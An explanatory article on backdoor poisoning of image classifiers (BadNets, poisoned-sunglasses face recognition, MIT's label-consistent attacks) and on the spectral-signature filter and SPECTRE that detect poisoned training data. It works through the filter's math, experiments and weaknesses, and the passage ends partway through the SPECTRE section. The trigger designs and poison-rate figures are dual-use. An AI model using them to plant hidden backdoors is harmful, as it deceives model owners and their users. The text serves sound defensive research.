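# Spectral signatures and label-consistent backdoor attacks: MIT's research on detecting poisoned training data

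## What is a backdoor attack on training data?

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a machine-learning model or its training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in the input, and then gives an answer the attacker picked in advance. The risk arises because people who build image classifiers and similar systems collect training examples from many outside sources and often cannot vet them properly. Two overlapping groups of researchers at MIT studied this problem in 2018 and 2019. One looked for a statistical trace that would let a dataset's owner find the tampered examples, while the other showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with images that look correctly labelled.

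### An aeroplane with one grey pixel

Both groups ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give a simple example of the attack. The attacker takes some aeroplane images, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey (it could pass for a bit of cloud), labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The victim then trains a network on the whole set as usual. Because these images look like aeroplanes, only the pixel supports the label "bird", and the network learns to treat it as strong evidence for that class. The trained network still classifies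 ordinary aeroplanes correctly, but it tends to classify aeroplanes with the grey pixel as birds.

The backdoor works more reliably when more training images are altered. With 250 altered images, the network classified 74.2% of test aeroplanes carrying the pixel as birds; with 500, it classified 89.8% as birds. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was about 92.3% in both cases, against 92.67% for the clean network, so an owner who tests the network only on unaltered images has no reason to suspect an attack. Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as installed only when it works about 90% of the time, and by that standard 250 images were too few for this pixel. Other marks were more effective. When they put one on 250 cat images labelled "horse", the network classified 99.8% of test cats carrying that mark as horses.

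### Where the attack came from

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the idea of a backdoor in a deep neural network in *BadNets* (2017). They were concerned about outsourced training. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a network that someone else has trained, and either supplier could be malicious.

Their first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the secret mark. They tried all ninety pairings of a true digit with a false one. The network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of marked images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then used American street signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the mark, and the network labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. When they put a real yellow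 Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to that of an honestly trained network. However, in the version where the sticker was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer might have noticed. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After a user adapted the American network to Swedish signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

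Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who has no access to the model, knows neither its design nor its training set, and can only add a few examples to the data, as a dishonest employee on a data-collection team might. They attacked a face-recognition system with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. After they added 57 photographs of faces with a particular pair of purple sunglasses, all labelled as one chosen person, the system identified more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as that person. The sunglasses could be faint in the training photographs. Chen and colleagues blended them in at 20% strength, so that each affected pixel was one fifth sunglasses and four fifths original face, and then used them at full strength at test time. Five poisoned images were enough if the attacker only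 wanted variations of a single photograph to pass as the chosen person.

The MIT work followed quickly. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry presented *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Montréal, held 2–8 December 2018 (NeurIPS review page, 2018). Li had by then moved to the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Mądry wrote up their attack twice. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* is an undated manuscript that circulated in 2018, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* is a fuller version from December 2019. "Clean-label" and "label-consistent" both mean here that every image the attacker supplies appears correctly labelled to a person. The attack is also part of Turner's 2019 master's thesis, *Exploring the landscape of backdoor attacks on deep neural network models*, which Mądry advised. The thesis adds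 a proposed defence, a relaxed form of differentially private training that stops a model from relying heavily on features present in only a few examples.

### How a backdoor differs from its neighbours

Attacks on training data are older than backdoors, and most of the earlier ones inserted bad examples to lower the model's accuracy. Turner and colleagues point out in the earlier manuscript that this is fairly easy to catch, because the owner can measure accuracy on a holdout set (examples kept out of training) and is unlikely to deploy a model that does badly on it. These attacks also tend to work only on simpler models, because a large network can memorise the bad examples and do as well as before on everything else.

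Some poisoning attacks try to make the model get a few particular test inputs wrong. Holdout testing will usually miss these attacks, but the attacker has to choose the inputs before training. A backdoor removes that restriction, since the attacker can later apply the trigger pattern to inputs that nobody had seen when the model was trained.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which involve no tampering with training. To make an adversarial example, the attacker takes an honestly trained network and computes a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. The attacker has to find a weakness that the network happens to have, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a pattern for the network to learn. An earlier adversarial attack on face recognition needed specially made glasses for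 each wearer, while the backdoor attack by Chen and colleagues could use one ordinary pair on many faces.

The two problems overlap. Tran and colleagues note that a network robust to every perturbation up to a certain size would also be robust to any backdoor pattern within that size. This is little help against their grey pixel, because letting even one pixel take any value allows a much larger perturbation than such networks are trained to withstand.

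### Terms and measurements

The *trigger* is the pattern that activates a backdoor, and the *target class* is the label the attacker wants the model to give. In the aeroplane example, the trigger is the grey pixel and the target class is "bird". A *poisoned example* is any training example that the attacker has inserted or altered.

The *attack success rate* measures how well the backdoor works. Turner and colleagues define it as

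Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test image, y its true label, T(x) the same image with the trigger added, f the trained model and t the target class. In words, it is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. The condition y ≠ t is easy to overlook. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, give a formula without it. On CIFAR-10 a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class, so under that formula a good network with no backdoor would score close to 10%.

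Papers also differ in which images they test and what they count as a success. The figures above from Tran and colleagues come only from images of the class that the attacker poisoned (aeroplanes, for the grey pixel), not from all nine non-target classes. Chen and colleagues count a success only if the model's confidence is above 0.85. Small differences in success rate between papers therefore mean very little.

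### What the attacker controls

Most of the later arguments depend on which of two threat models applies. In the weaker one, the attacker only supplies data and the victim does the training. Chen and colleagues and both MIT groups assume this, but the MIT groups assume an attacker who knows more. Tran and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. Turner and colleagues make similar assumptions. They reason that most practitioners use the same standard designs and that public datasets exist for most kinds of input. They also test an attacker who knows less.

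In the stronger threat model, the attacker also controls training. In *BadNets*, this attacker is a malicious supplier who may add data, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the network's weights by hand. Gu and colleagues used this control in some of their digit experiments, where training did not converge until they changed the learning rate and the number of images per training step. An attacker who only supplies data could not have made these changes.

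The distinction matters for any defence that filters the training set. Such a defence suits a victim who holds the data and trains the model. A customer who receives a finished network may never see the poisoned examples. A supplier who controls training can also influence the network's internal activations, which the MIT filter uses to find poisoned examples.

### Two ways of stating the poison rate

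The *poison rate*, often written ε, is the share of the training data that is poisoned, but papers calculate it differently. Tran and colleagues state it as a share of one class, as do Turner and colleagues in most of their experiments. Abbasi and colleagues define it as a share of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, the same number of poisoned images gives a rate ten times higher when stated as a share of one class.

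| Poisoned images | Share of one class | Share of the training set | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% | Turner and colleagues |
| 250 | 5% | 0.5% | Tran and colleagues |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% | Turner and colleagues |
| 500 | 10% | 1% | Tran and colleagues |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% | Turner and colleagues |

(Tran and colleagues add their poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones, so 250 images are strictly 4.8% of the enlarged class. The round figure is the one in use.)

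Readers can easily misread poisoning percentages, because some are given as a share of the whole training set and others as a share of one class. Gu and colleagues report that their digit attack works with poisoned images at 10% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 that would be 5,000 images, as many as an entire class and ten times what Tran and colleagues mean by 10%. The sunglasses attack's 57 photographs are about 0.01% of the 600,000 in its dataset. But the dataset has fewer than 470 photographs per person on average, so they would make up roughly a tenth of a typical person's class.

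Both conventions are valid. The share of the whole set indicates how much of the data an attacker has to corrupt. The share of the class matters more for a filter that examines one class at a time, as the MIT filter does.

### Representations and the shape of a cloud

That filter works on the network's *learned representation* of each image, not on its pixels. A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before using learned weights and passes on the results, which are called its activations. The learned representation of an image is the vector of its activations at one chosen layer, usually a late one, where the numbers have more to do with what the network uses for classification than with individual pixels. Gu and colleagues had already found some evidence that triggers are visible at this level. In the last convolutional layer of one of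 their street-sign networks, three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was in the image.

Suppose we take every training image labelled "bird" and plot its representation as a point, in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. The result is a cloud of points, and its *covariance* describes how the cloud spreads around its centre. If the points are r₁, …, rₙ and their average is r̄, the covariance matrix is

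C = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)(rᵢ − r̄)ᵀ.

For any direction v (a vector of length one), vᵀCv is the variance of the cloud along v, or the average squared distance from the centre measured only in that direction. The *top direction of variation* is the v that makes this variance largest. For a cigar-shaped cloud, it is the long axis.

A small group of unusual points can change the direction of a cloud's long axis. If a round cloud has variance 1 in every direction, and an equally round clump centred ten units away replaces 5% of its points, the variance along the line joining the two centres rises to 5.75. It stays at 1 in every direction perpendicular to that line, so the long axis now points toward the clump. If the clump is only two units away, the variance along the line rises to just 1.19. A real class is never perfectly round, and ordinary differences between birds could easily hide such a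 small increase. Tran and colleagues expected poisoned images to behave like the distant clump.

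## How does the spectral signature method find poisoned examples?

To look for that distant clump, the MIT filter computes the long axis of each class's cloud of learned representations. It then deletes the images furthest out along that axis. Tran and colleagues call the trace that poisoned images leave in the covariance a *spectral signature*, because the spectrum of a cloud's covariance matrix is the set of variances along the cloud's main directions. The owner can use the filter without a separate set of clean images and without knowing the trigger or the target class.

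### The procedure

In plain terms, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset in the usual way. If the data contain a working backdoor attack, this network will learn the backdoor.
2. Choose a layer. Taking one class at a time, run each of its n training images through the network and record the learned representation R(xᵢ), a vector of d numbers.
3. Average these vectors to get R̄, and subtract R̄ from each of them. The results form the rows of an n × d matrix M.
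4. Compute the top right singular vector v of M, which points along the top direction of variation of the class.
5. Give each image an *outlier score*, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)². This is its squared distance from the class average, measured only along v.
6. Delete the 1.5ε images with the highest scores, where ε is the defender's upper bound on the number of poisoned images.
7. After treating every class in this way, train a new network on the remaining images, starting from fresh random weights.

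The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary (v and −v work equally well), so the score squares the distance to treat both sides of the average alike. Training from scratch in the last step matters because the first network already contains the backdoor, and Gu and colleagues had found that a backdoor can partly survive retraining.

Other researchers have kept the method almost unchanged. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) describe it in *SPECTRE* using the absolute distance instead of the squared distance, which gives the same ranking. They also keep the factor of 1.5 in their own filter. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) restates the same steps for models of source code.

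Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image classifier built from blocks called residual units. They took the representation from the second-to-last unit because the filter removed the most poisoned images there, on average. A real defender cannot choose a layer this way because they do not know which images are poisoned. However, the method worked on many of the later layers, so the choice is less critical.

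### Ten images in two dimensions

Suppose a class has ten images and the network represents each with two numbers. Eight clean images form a small grid around the point (6, 1), and two poisoned images lie at (2, 7) and (0, 5). The average of all ten is (5, 2), and the covariance matrix has 4.8 on the diagonal and −3.8 off it. Its top direction is v = (1, −1)/√2. The variance is 8.6 along v and 1.0 perpendicular to it. The outlier score for an image at (a, b) is (a − b − 3)²/2.

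| Representation | Kind | Length of vector | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | poisoned | 7.28 | 32 |
| (0, 5) | poisoned | 5.00 | 32 |
| (7, 0) | clean | 7.00 | 8 |
| (6, 0) | clean | 6.00 | 4.5 |
| (7, 1) | clean | 7.07 | 4.5 |
| (5, 0) | clean | 5.00 | 2 |
| (7, 2) | clean | 7.28 | 2 |
| (5, 1) | clean | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| (6, 2) | clean | 6.32 | 0.5 |
| (5, 2) | clean | 5.39 | 0 |

A defender who assumes at most two poisoned images deletes three images, the two poisoned ones and the clean one at (7, 0). Vector length would not have identified the poisoned images, because one is as long as the shortest clean vector and the other is as long as the longest. The line at right angles to v would not have separated them either, because (2, 7) falls in the same place on it as (7, 2), and (0, 5) in the same place as (5, 0).

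### What the defender has to guess, and what it costs

The defender has to supply ε but cannot observe it directly. Suppose an attacker adds 500 images to a CIFAR-10 class and the defender assumes 250. The filter then deletes 375 images from that class, so at least 125 poisoned images remain even if the ranking is perfect. Hayase and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 63% with a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images.

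If the defender overestimates the number of poisoned images, the filter deletes extra clean images from every class, because the defender does not know which one the attacker chose. With a bound of 500, the filter deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so the owner loses at least 7,000 of the 50,000 clean images (14%), or 15% if nobody attacked the dataset. The filter picks the images furthest from the class average along the class's main axis, rather than a random sample. This barely reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks, but an owner whose rare cases matter more might reasonably object. Hayase and colleagues later added a step that identifies the target class first, so that only one class has to lose images.

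The singular value decomposition takes little computation. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer asked whether it would be practical in large applications. The algorithm needs only the first singular vector for each class, and on a dataset like CIFAR-10, training the network twice takes more computation than finding those vectors.

### Why pixels, lengths and random directions fail

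A simpler filter might avoid the first training run or the choice of direction. Tran and colleagues compared several possibilities on a class with 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones. For each image, they plotted the length of its vector, its projection on a random direction and its projection on the top singular vector, using both raw pixels and learned representations. Only the projection on the top singular vector of the learned representations separated the two groups clearly.

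The method fails on raw pixels because differences in brightness, background and pose between photographs of the same kind of object hide the trigger. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a one-pixel trigger changes only three of them. Tran and colleagues also tried the filter on pixels without data augmentation, the random flips and shifts usually applied to training images. This kept the trigger in the same place in every poisoned image, but the signal was still too weak.

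The lengths of the learned representations did better than that, but the two groups still overlapped substantially. Other figures in the paper suggest this is because the poison moved the average representation almost at right angles to itself, which hardly changes its length. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class, the average moved by 6.194 units, but its length only rose from 78.751 to 78.855.

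A random direction fails because the representations have so many dimensions. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically captures about 1/√d of the distance between two points. The CIFAR-10 representations in the experiments by Hayase and colleagues have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical fraction is about 1/64. If the data were spread equally in every direction, a gap of ten standard deviations would shrink to about a sixth of a standard deviation.

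The top direction can also fail to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Hayase and colleagues repeated the comparison with 125 poisoned images, divided among three different trigger pixels. The top direction of the learned representations did not separate the two groups until the researchers rescaled the data with robust whitening. Before that, the clean images varied more along an unrelated direction than the whole class did along the direction that separated the poisoned images.

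### Why training might amplify the trigger

The method depends on the trained network turning a change in three input numbers into a large shift in the representation. Tran and colleagues argue that training favours this because the trigger alone strongly indicates the label. In the aeroplane example, the grey pixel has to outweigh everything else in the image, so it should be prominent in the features of the later layers.

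Tran and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition. The contrast between pixels and later layers is consistent with it, as are their tests on a second network design, VGG, which gave qualitatively similar results. In a published review, one NeurIPS reviewer linked the amplification to overparameterisation, meaning that the network has far more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the data. The reviewer wondered whether the separation would survive distilling the trained network into a much smaller one, and asked for an experiment that varied the number of filters. The VGG tests do not settle that question, since the two designs differ in more than size.

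The argument also doesn't show that training must place poisoned images far from clean ones. Training rewards the network for giving the right output, and a network that put the altered aeroplanes among the clean birds would fit the labels just as well. Tran and colleagues regard the signature as "a certain barrier" to attackers, who would have to find a way to stop training from creating it.

### The roots in robust statistics

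The idea of looking at the top direction comes from robust statistics, the study of estimation when some of the data are bad. Two papers from 2016 gave fast methods for a basic problem in this field, estimating the average of high-dimensional data when an adversary controls a small share of the points. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, including Jerry Li, wrote *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala wrote *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*.

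Estimating each coordinate separately can produce a large total error in high dimensions. An adversary who controls a share ε of the points can shift each estimate by about ε, and across d dimensions these errors combine to about ε√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the total is 64 times the error in one dimension, even if no single coordinate looks suspicious.

Diakonikolas and colleagues address this by examining the covariance. If a few bad points have moved the average a long way, many of them must lie far from it in a common direction, which increases the variance in that direction. Their filter finds the direction of greatest variance, then either accepts the average as good enough or removes the points that lie too far out and repeats the test on the rest.

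Li now teaches this material, as University of Washington's *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025) records. University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) uses the term "spectral signature" for the general phenomenon and states it as an inequality:

‖μ_g − μ̂‖ ≤ (√(2Cε) + √(ε‖Σ̂‖)) / (1 − ε).

Here μ_g is the average of the good points, μ̂ is the average of the observed data, C is a limit on the variance of the good points in any direction, and ‖Σ̂‖ is the variance of the observed data along its top direction, the one in which it varies most. If ‖Σ̂‖ is small, the inequality guarantees that the bad points have not moved the average far. If it is large, the top direction can be used to look for them.

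The backdoor filter uses only the second half of this procedure. It deletes a fixed number of images from every class in a single pass, without checking whether the top variance is suspiciously large. Its task is also harder than estimating an average, where a bad point near the average does little harm and can be left in. A defender wants to remove even the poisoned images near the average, because they still carry the trigger.

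The earlier theory also requires a known ε, but Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a workaround in which the statistician runs the method with a range of guesses and uses further samples to choose among the results. This would be difficult to do here. The defender could retrain a network for each guess, but all of the networks would probably do well on ordinary images, and without the trigger the defender has no direct way to tell which of them still has the backdoor.

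Lai and colleagues warn against relying on one direction. An adversary can place two points very far out on opposite sides of the average. These create a huge variance along the line between them without moving the average, so the top direction carries no information about the other bad points. Discarding everything beyond a certain distance does not fully solve this, because the adversary can use a tenth of the bad points as a decoy within that distance and put the rest at right angles to it. Lai and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps the top half of all the directions and repeats the procedure inside that smaller space. The MIT filter keeps only one direction, so its theory has to assume there are no such decoys.

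### When does the top direction separate the two groups?

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the method should work. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones, with averages μ_D and μ_W and covariance matrices Σ_D and Σ_W. The defender sees a mixture of the two, F = (1 − ε)D + εW, where ε is now the poisoned share of that class. Let μ_F be the average of the mixture and v its top direction. Tran and colleagues call D and W *ε-spectrally separable* if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

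Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t ] < ε for a clean X, and

Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t ] < ε for a poisoned X.

The quantity between the bars is the distance from the class average along v, and its square is the outlier score. The definition requires that less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie farther than the threshold t from the average along v, and that less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie closer than t. The ten-image example meets the definition with t = 4, because its clean images lie at most 2.83 from the average along v and its poisoned images lie 5.66 from it.

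The definition of separability does not guarantee that removing the top ε share of a class will remove all the poison, although Tran and colleagues say it essentially does. In a class of 5,000 images with 500 poisoned, the definition allows almost 450 clean images to lie beyond the threshold and does not require the poisoned images to rank above them. In the worst case, the 750 deleted images would include those 450, leaving about 200 poisoned images in the data. To be sure of catching every poisoned image beyond the threshold, a defender would have to delete nearly 2ε of the class.

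Their main lemma says how far apart the averages need to be. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then D and W are ε-spectrally separable. The limit on the variance of the poisoned group is what excludes the decoys that Lai and colleagues describe, or at least makes them expensive, since poison that is more spread out raises σ² and with it the required gap.

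The proof starts by splitting up the covariance of the mixture. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W. The clean average lies at a distance ε‖Δ‖ from μ_F, and the poisoned average lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ away on the opposite side. Adding the spread within each group to the spread caused by these offsets gives

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is the spectral signature. It adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages and none in perpendicular directions. For the round cloud described earlier, with 5% of its points in a clump ten units away, this term is 4.75, which is why the variance rose from 1 to 5.75.

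Next comes the top direction. By definition, no direction has more variance than v, so the variance along v is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The spread within the groups can supply at most σ² of that, and the rest has to come from the gap:

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ vᵀΣ_F v ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩².

Under the lemma's condition, σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. For any ε below one half, substituting this bound gives ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖² ≥ 4σ²/ε. So v lies within about 35 degrees of the line between the averages, and projecting the points onto v preserves at least about 82% of the gap between those averages.

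The final step uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with variance at most σ² lands more than a distance s from its average with probability at most σ²/s². At s = σ/√ε, this bound is ε. The two averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v, so a threshold about halfway between them is roughly σ/√ε from each. At most about a fraction ε of each group can then fall on the wrong side.

The constants in the paper are slightly inconsistent. It states the intermediate result as 2σ²/ε, but its inequalities give 4σ²/ε, which the last step needs. The printed proof also omits a factor of 1 − 2ε, which arises because the outlier score measures distance from the class average in both directions. With that factor restored, the argument works with the constant 6 for ε up to about 5%, but at 10% it needs a constant of about 7.4. Tran and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants and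 that different ones would not change the interpretation. That seems fair, since the main point is how the required gap depends on ε.

### How large a gap the lemma requires

Taking the square root of the condition gives a gap of at least √(6/ε) times σ. The paper's supplement also gives a version for a finite sample of images, with 10 in place of 6.

| Poisoned share of the class | Gap required by the lemma | Gap required by the finite-sample version |
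|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 31.6σ |

These are large distances, especially since σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction of the cloud. Even the clump ten units from the round cloud falls just short of the 11 the lemma requires at a 5% poison rate. The required distance grows as the poison rate falls, because a smaller group contributes less variance and must be further away to stand out from the ordinary spread of the class. The top direction is therefore less reliable against an attacker who can succeed with fewer images.

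The finite-sample version also requires the class to contain at least on the order of d log n/ε images. With d = 4,096 dimensions, n = 5,000 images and a poison rate ε of 10% of the class, this is about 350,000. The constant is unspecified, but a CIFAR-10 class is about 70 times smaller than that, so the guarantee is unlikely to apply to the experiments.

The lemma holds whether or not the second group is malicious. A small group of unpoisoned images far from the rest of its class would produce the same extra term in the covariance, and the filter would delete those images. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this problem, noting that a class such as "mammals" may contain bears, dogs and cats. Tran and colleagues had tested a merged class of cats and dogs, but the reviewer remained concerned after their reply because the paper had no test on harmless outliers or on classes made up of sharply distinct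 groups.

### Do the measured gaps meet the condition?

Tran and colleagues report figures that allow a rough check of the lemma, though they do not compare it with their data themselves. For two attacks, they list how far the poisoned images moved the class's average representation, and the top singular values before and after those images were added. These figures need some interpretation because the singular values are described as those of the centred data matrix in the text but those of the covariance matrix in the caption, and the number of poisoned images is not given beside them.

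This estimate follows the text's reading and assumes 500 poisoned images added to 5,000, as in the comparison of pixels and representations. The poisoned share of the class, ε, is therefore 1/11. Adding the poison moves the average by ε‖Δ‖, so a shift of 6.194 in the bird class means ‖Δ‖ is 11 × 6.194, or about 68, and ‖Δ‖² is about 4,600. The top singular value for the clean birds is 1,194, which, squared and divided by 5,000, gives a variance of about 285 along the top direction. Since σ² is therefore at least 285, the lemma requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800.

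| | Aeroplanes added to birds | Cars added to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Implied ‖Δ‖² | about 4,600 | about 6,500 |
| Top variance of the clean class | about 285 | about 207 |
| ‖Δ‖² required by the lemma | about 18,800 | about 13,700 |
| Actual gap (the lemma requires 8.1σ) | 4.0σ | 5.6σ |

Neither attack meets the condition, because ‖Δ‖² is too small by a factor of four for the bird class and about two for the cat class. The other readings do not change this conclusion. If the singular values belong to the covariance matrix, σ² is much larger, which makes the shortfall much larger too. If the attacker added only 250 images, the text's reading becomes inconsistent, since the gap alone would create more variance in the bird class than the paper reports for the whole class.

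The filter still removed all but seven of the 500 poisoned aeroplanes. This is consistent with the lemma, which gives a sufficient condition that has to cover the worst case. Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with very heavy tails, and σ² is the variance in the widest direction, which may be larger than the variance of the clean images along v. The ten-image example also fails the condition, since its ‖Δ‖² is 50 and the lemma requires 60, yet the filter ranks both poisoned images first. The lemma therefore gives a reason to look along the top direction but does not explain why the filter succeeded on these images.

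The measured singular values come closer to an explanation. On the same reading, the top variance of the bird class rises from about 285 to 473 when the aeroplanes are added. If the aeroplanes are no more spread out than the birds, the gap between the groups has to account for the increase. This requires v to capture at least 49% of ‖Δ‖², which puts it within about 46 degrees of the line between the two averages. For the cats, v must capture at least 81%, which puts it within about 26 degrees. In both classes, v had turned substantially toward the poison, even though the gap was well below what the lemma requires.

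## How well does the filter work, and how was it strengthened?

The lemma does not explain the filter's success, so the evidence that the filter works comes from experiments. In the first, Tran and colleagues removed nearly all the poisoned examples from CIFAR-10, which eliminated the backdoors. Later researchers found simple attacks that the filter missed, and a group at the University of Washington built a stronger version called SPECTRE.

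### The 2018 experiments

Tran and colleagues used eight pairs of classes. They chose four by hand, such as aeroplanes labelled as birds, and four at random, such as ships labelled as frogs. Each trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. They designed a few triggers by hand and chose the shape, position and colour of the rest at random. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class and ran the full procedure on a ResNet.

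| Attack | Poisoned images | Success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Same error in a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Aeroplanes as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
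| Cats as horses | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter did worst on the aeroplane attack with 250 images, where it left 57 poisoned images in the data. These were too few to reinstall the backdoor, and attack success fell to 2.0%. The full results cover 36 runs, with 18 triggers tested at both rates. The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs, and in 35 of the 36, the final attack success was no more than one percentage point above the clean network's error rate. Ordinary accuracy after retraining was between 92.2% and 93.0%, so deleting clean images made no visible difference.

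The filter missed the most poisoned images when the backdoor was weak. With 250 poisoned images, it left at most one behind in each of the twelve attacks that had succeeded more than 90% of the time. Its five worst results all came from attacks that had succeeded less often than that. This fits the idea that the signature comes from the network's reliance on the trigger, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger should separate the poisoned images less from the rest of the class.

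The results for VGG, the second network design, cover only attacks with 500 poisoned images, because attacks with 250 often failed to install the backdoor. The filter removed all the poisoned images in 13 of 18 attacks and left at most 23 in each of the others. Attack success after retraining was never more than 0.7 percentage points above the clean network's error rate.

Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", but its extra variety did not hide the poison either. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs when they labelled cars as pets, and left at most six when they labelled pets as cars.

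### What the reviewers asked for

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers thought that Tran and colleagues had tested the filter too narrowly, and one of them still placed the paper just below the threshold for acceptance after reading the reply. Both wanted to know how an attacker who knew about the filter might try to evade it. All the attackers in the final paper act as if nobody will filter the data, so its results provide little evidence about *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

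The final paper meets some of the other requests more fully. It includes results on VGG, which address the complaint about testing only one network design, although CIFAR-10 is still the only dataset. The "pets" experiment only partly addresses the worry that the filter would flag harmless subgroups. The reviewer who raised it argued that dogs vary widely but don't fall into separate groups, because there are many breeds between a Great Dane and a chihuahua. The experiment combined cats and dogs, which are among the most similar classes in CIFAR-10, so combining ships and frogs would have been a harder test.

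One reviewer also noticed that the paper contradicts itself on whether 250 poisoned images are enough, and the final version still does. According to the introduction, 250 are enough for more than 90% success, but in the experimental section, 250 were too few for the two hand-designed triggers used as illustrations. The full results largely resolve this by showing that the answer depends on the trigger. With 250 images, 12 of the 18 triggers passed 90% and the other six ranged from 74.2% to 89.8%. The two triggers used as illustrations were among the weaker ones.

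### When ordinary variation hides the poison

Hayase and colleagues reproduced the set-up with a one-pixel trigger on trucks labelled as deer, a pairing not among the original eight. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral filter removed 471 and the backdoor disappeared. With 250, it removed only 103, and attack success after retraining was 88.0%, compared with 89.0% without any defence. When there were 125 poisoned images, the filter removed none of them.

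As with three trigger pixels, the cause is that an unrelated direction has more variance than the one that separates the poison. Suppose the clean images of a class differ mainly in their backgrounds. Their variance is 100 along an axis that reflects the background and 1 along an axis that responds to the trigger. Poisoned images replace 5% of the class and have the same spread as the clean ones, but are centred six units away on the trigger axis.

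The poisoned and clean images are six standard deviations apart on the trigger axis and hardly overlap. But the gap adds only 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71 to the variance on that axis, bringing it to 2.71. The background axis still has a variance of 100, so it is the top direction, and the filter deletes the images with the most unusual backgrounds. It catches about 7.5% of the poison, the same share that it deletes from the whole class. The trigger axis would become the top direction only if the poisoned images were more than 45 units from the clean ones.

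In some of the real experiments, the filter did worse than chance. It removed none of the 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel pattern, while deleting images at random would have removed four or five. It removed two of the 250 images poisoned with a faint striped pattern, while random deletion would have removed about 18. In these cases, the poisoned images apparently lay closer to the middle of the class along the top direction than the clean images did.

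### How SPECTRE works

Hayase and colleagues' answer was to measure how much the clean images vary in each direction and then cancel that variation out. This operation is called *whitening*. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean images' average and covariance, each representation h becomes

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂).

After whitening, the clean images have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so any direction with a much larger variance is suspicious. In the example, whitening divides positions on the background axis by ten and leaves the trigger axis unchanged.

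| | Background axis | Trigger axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the clean images | 100 | 1 |
| Variance of the whole class, with poison | 100 | 2.71 |
| The whole class, whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 |
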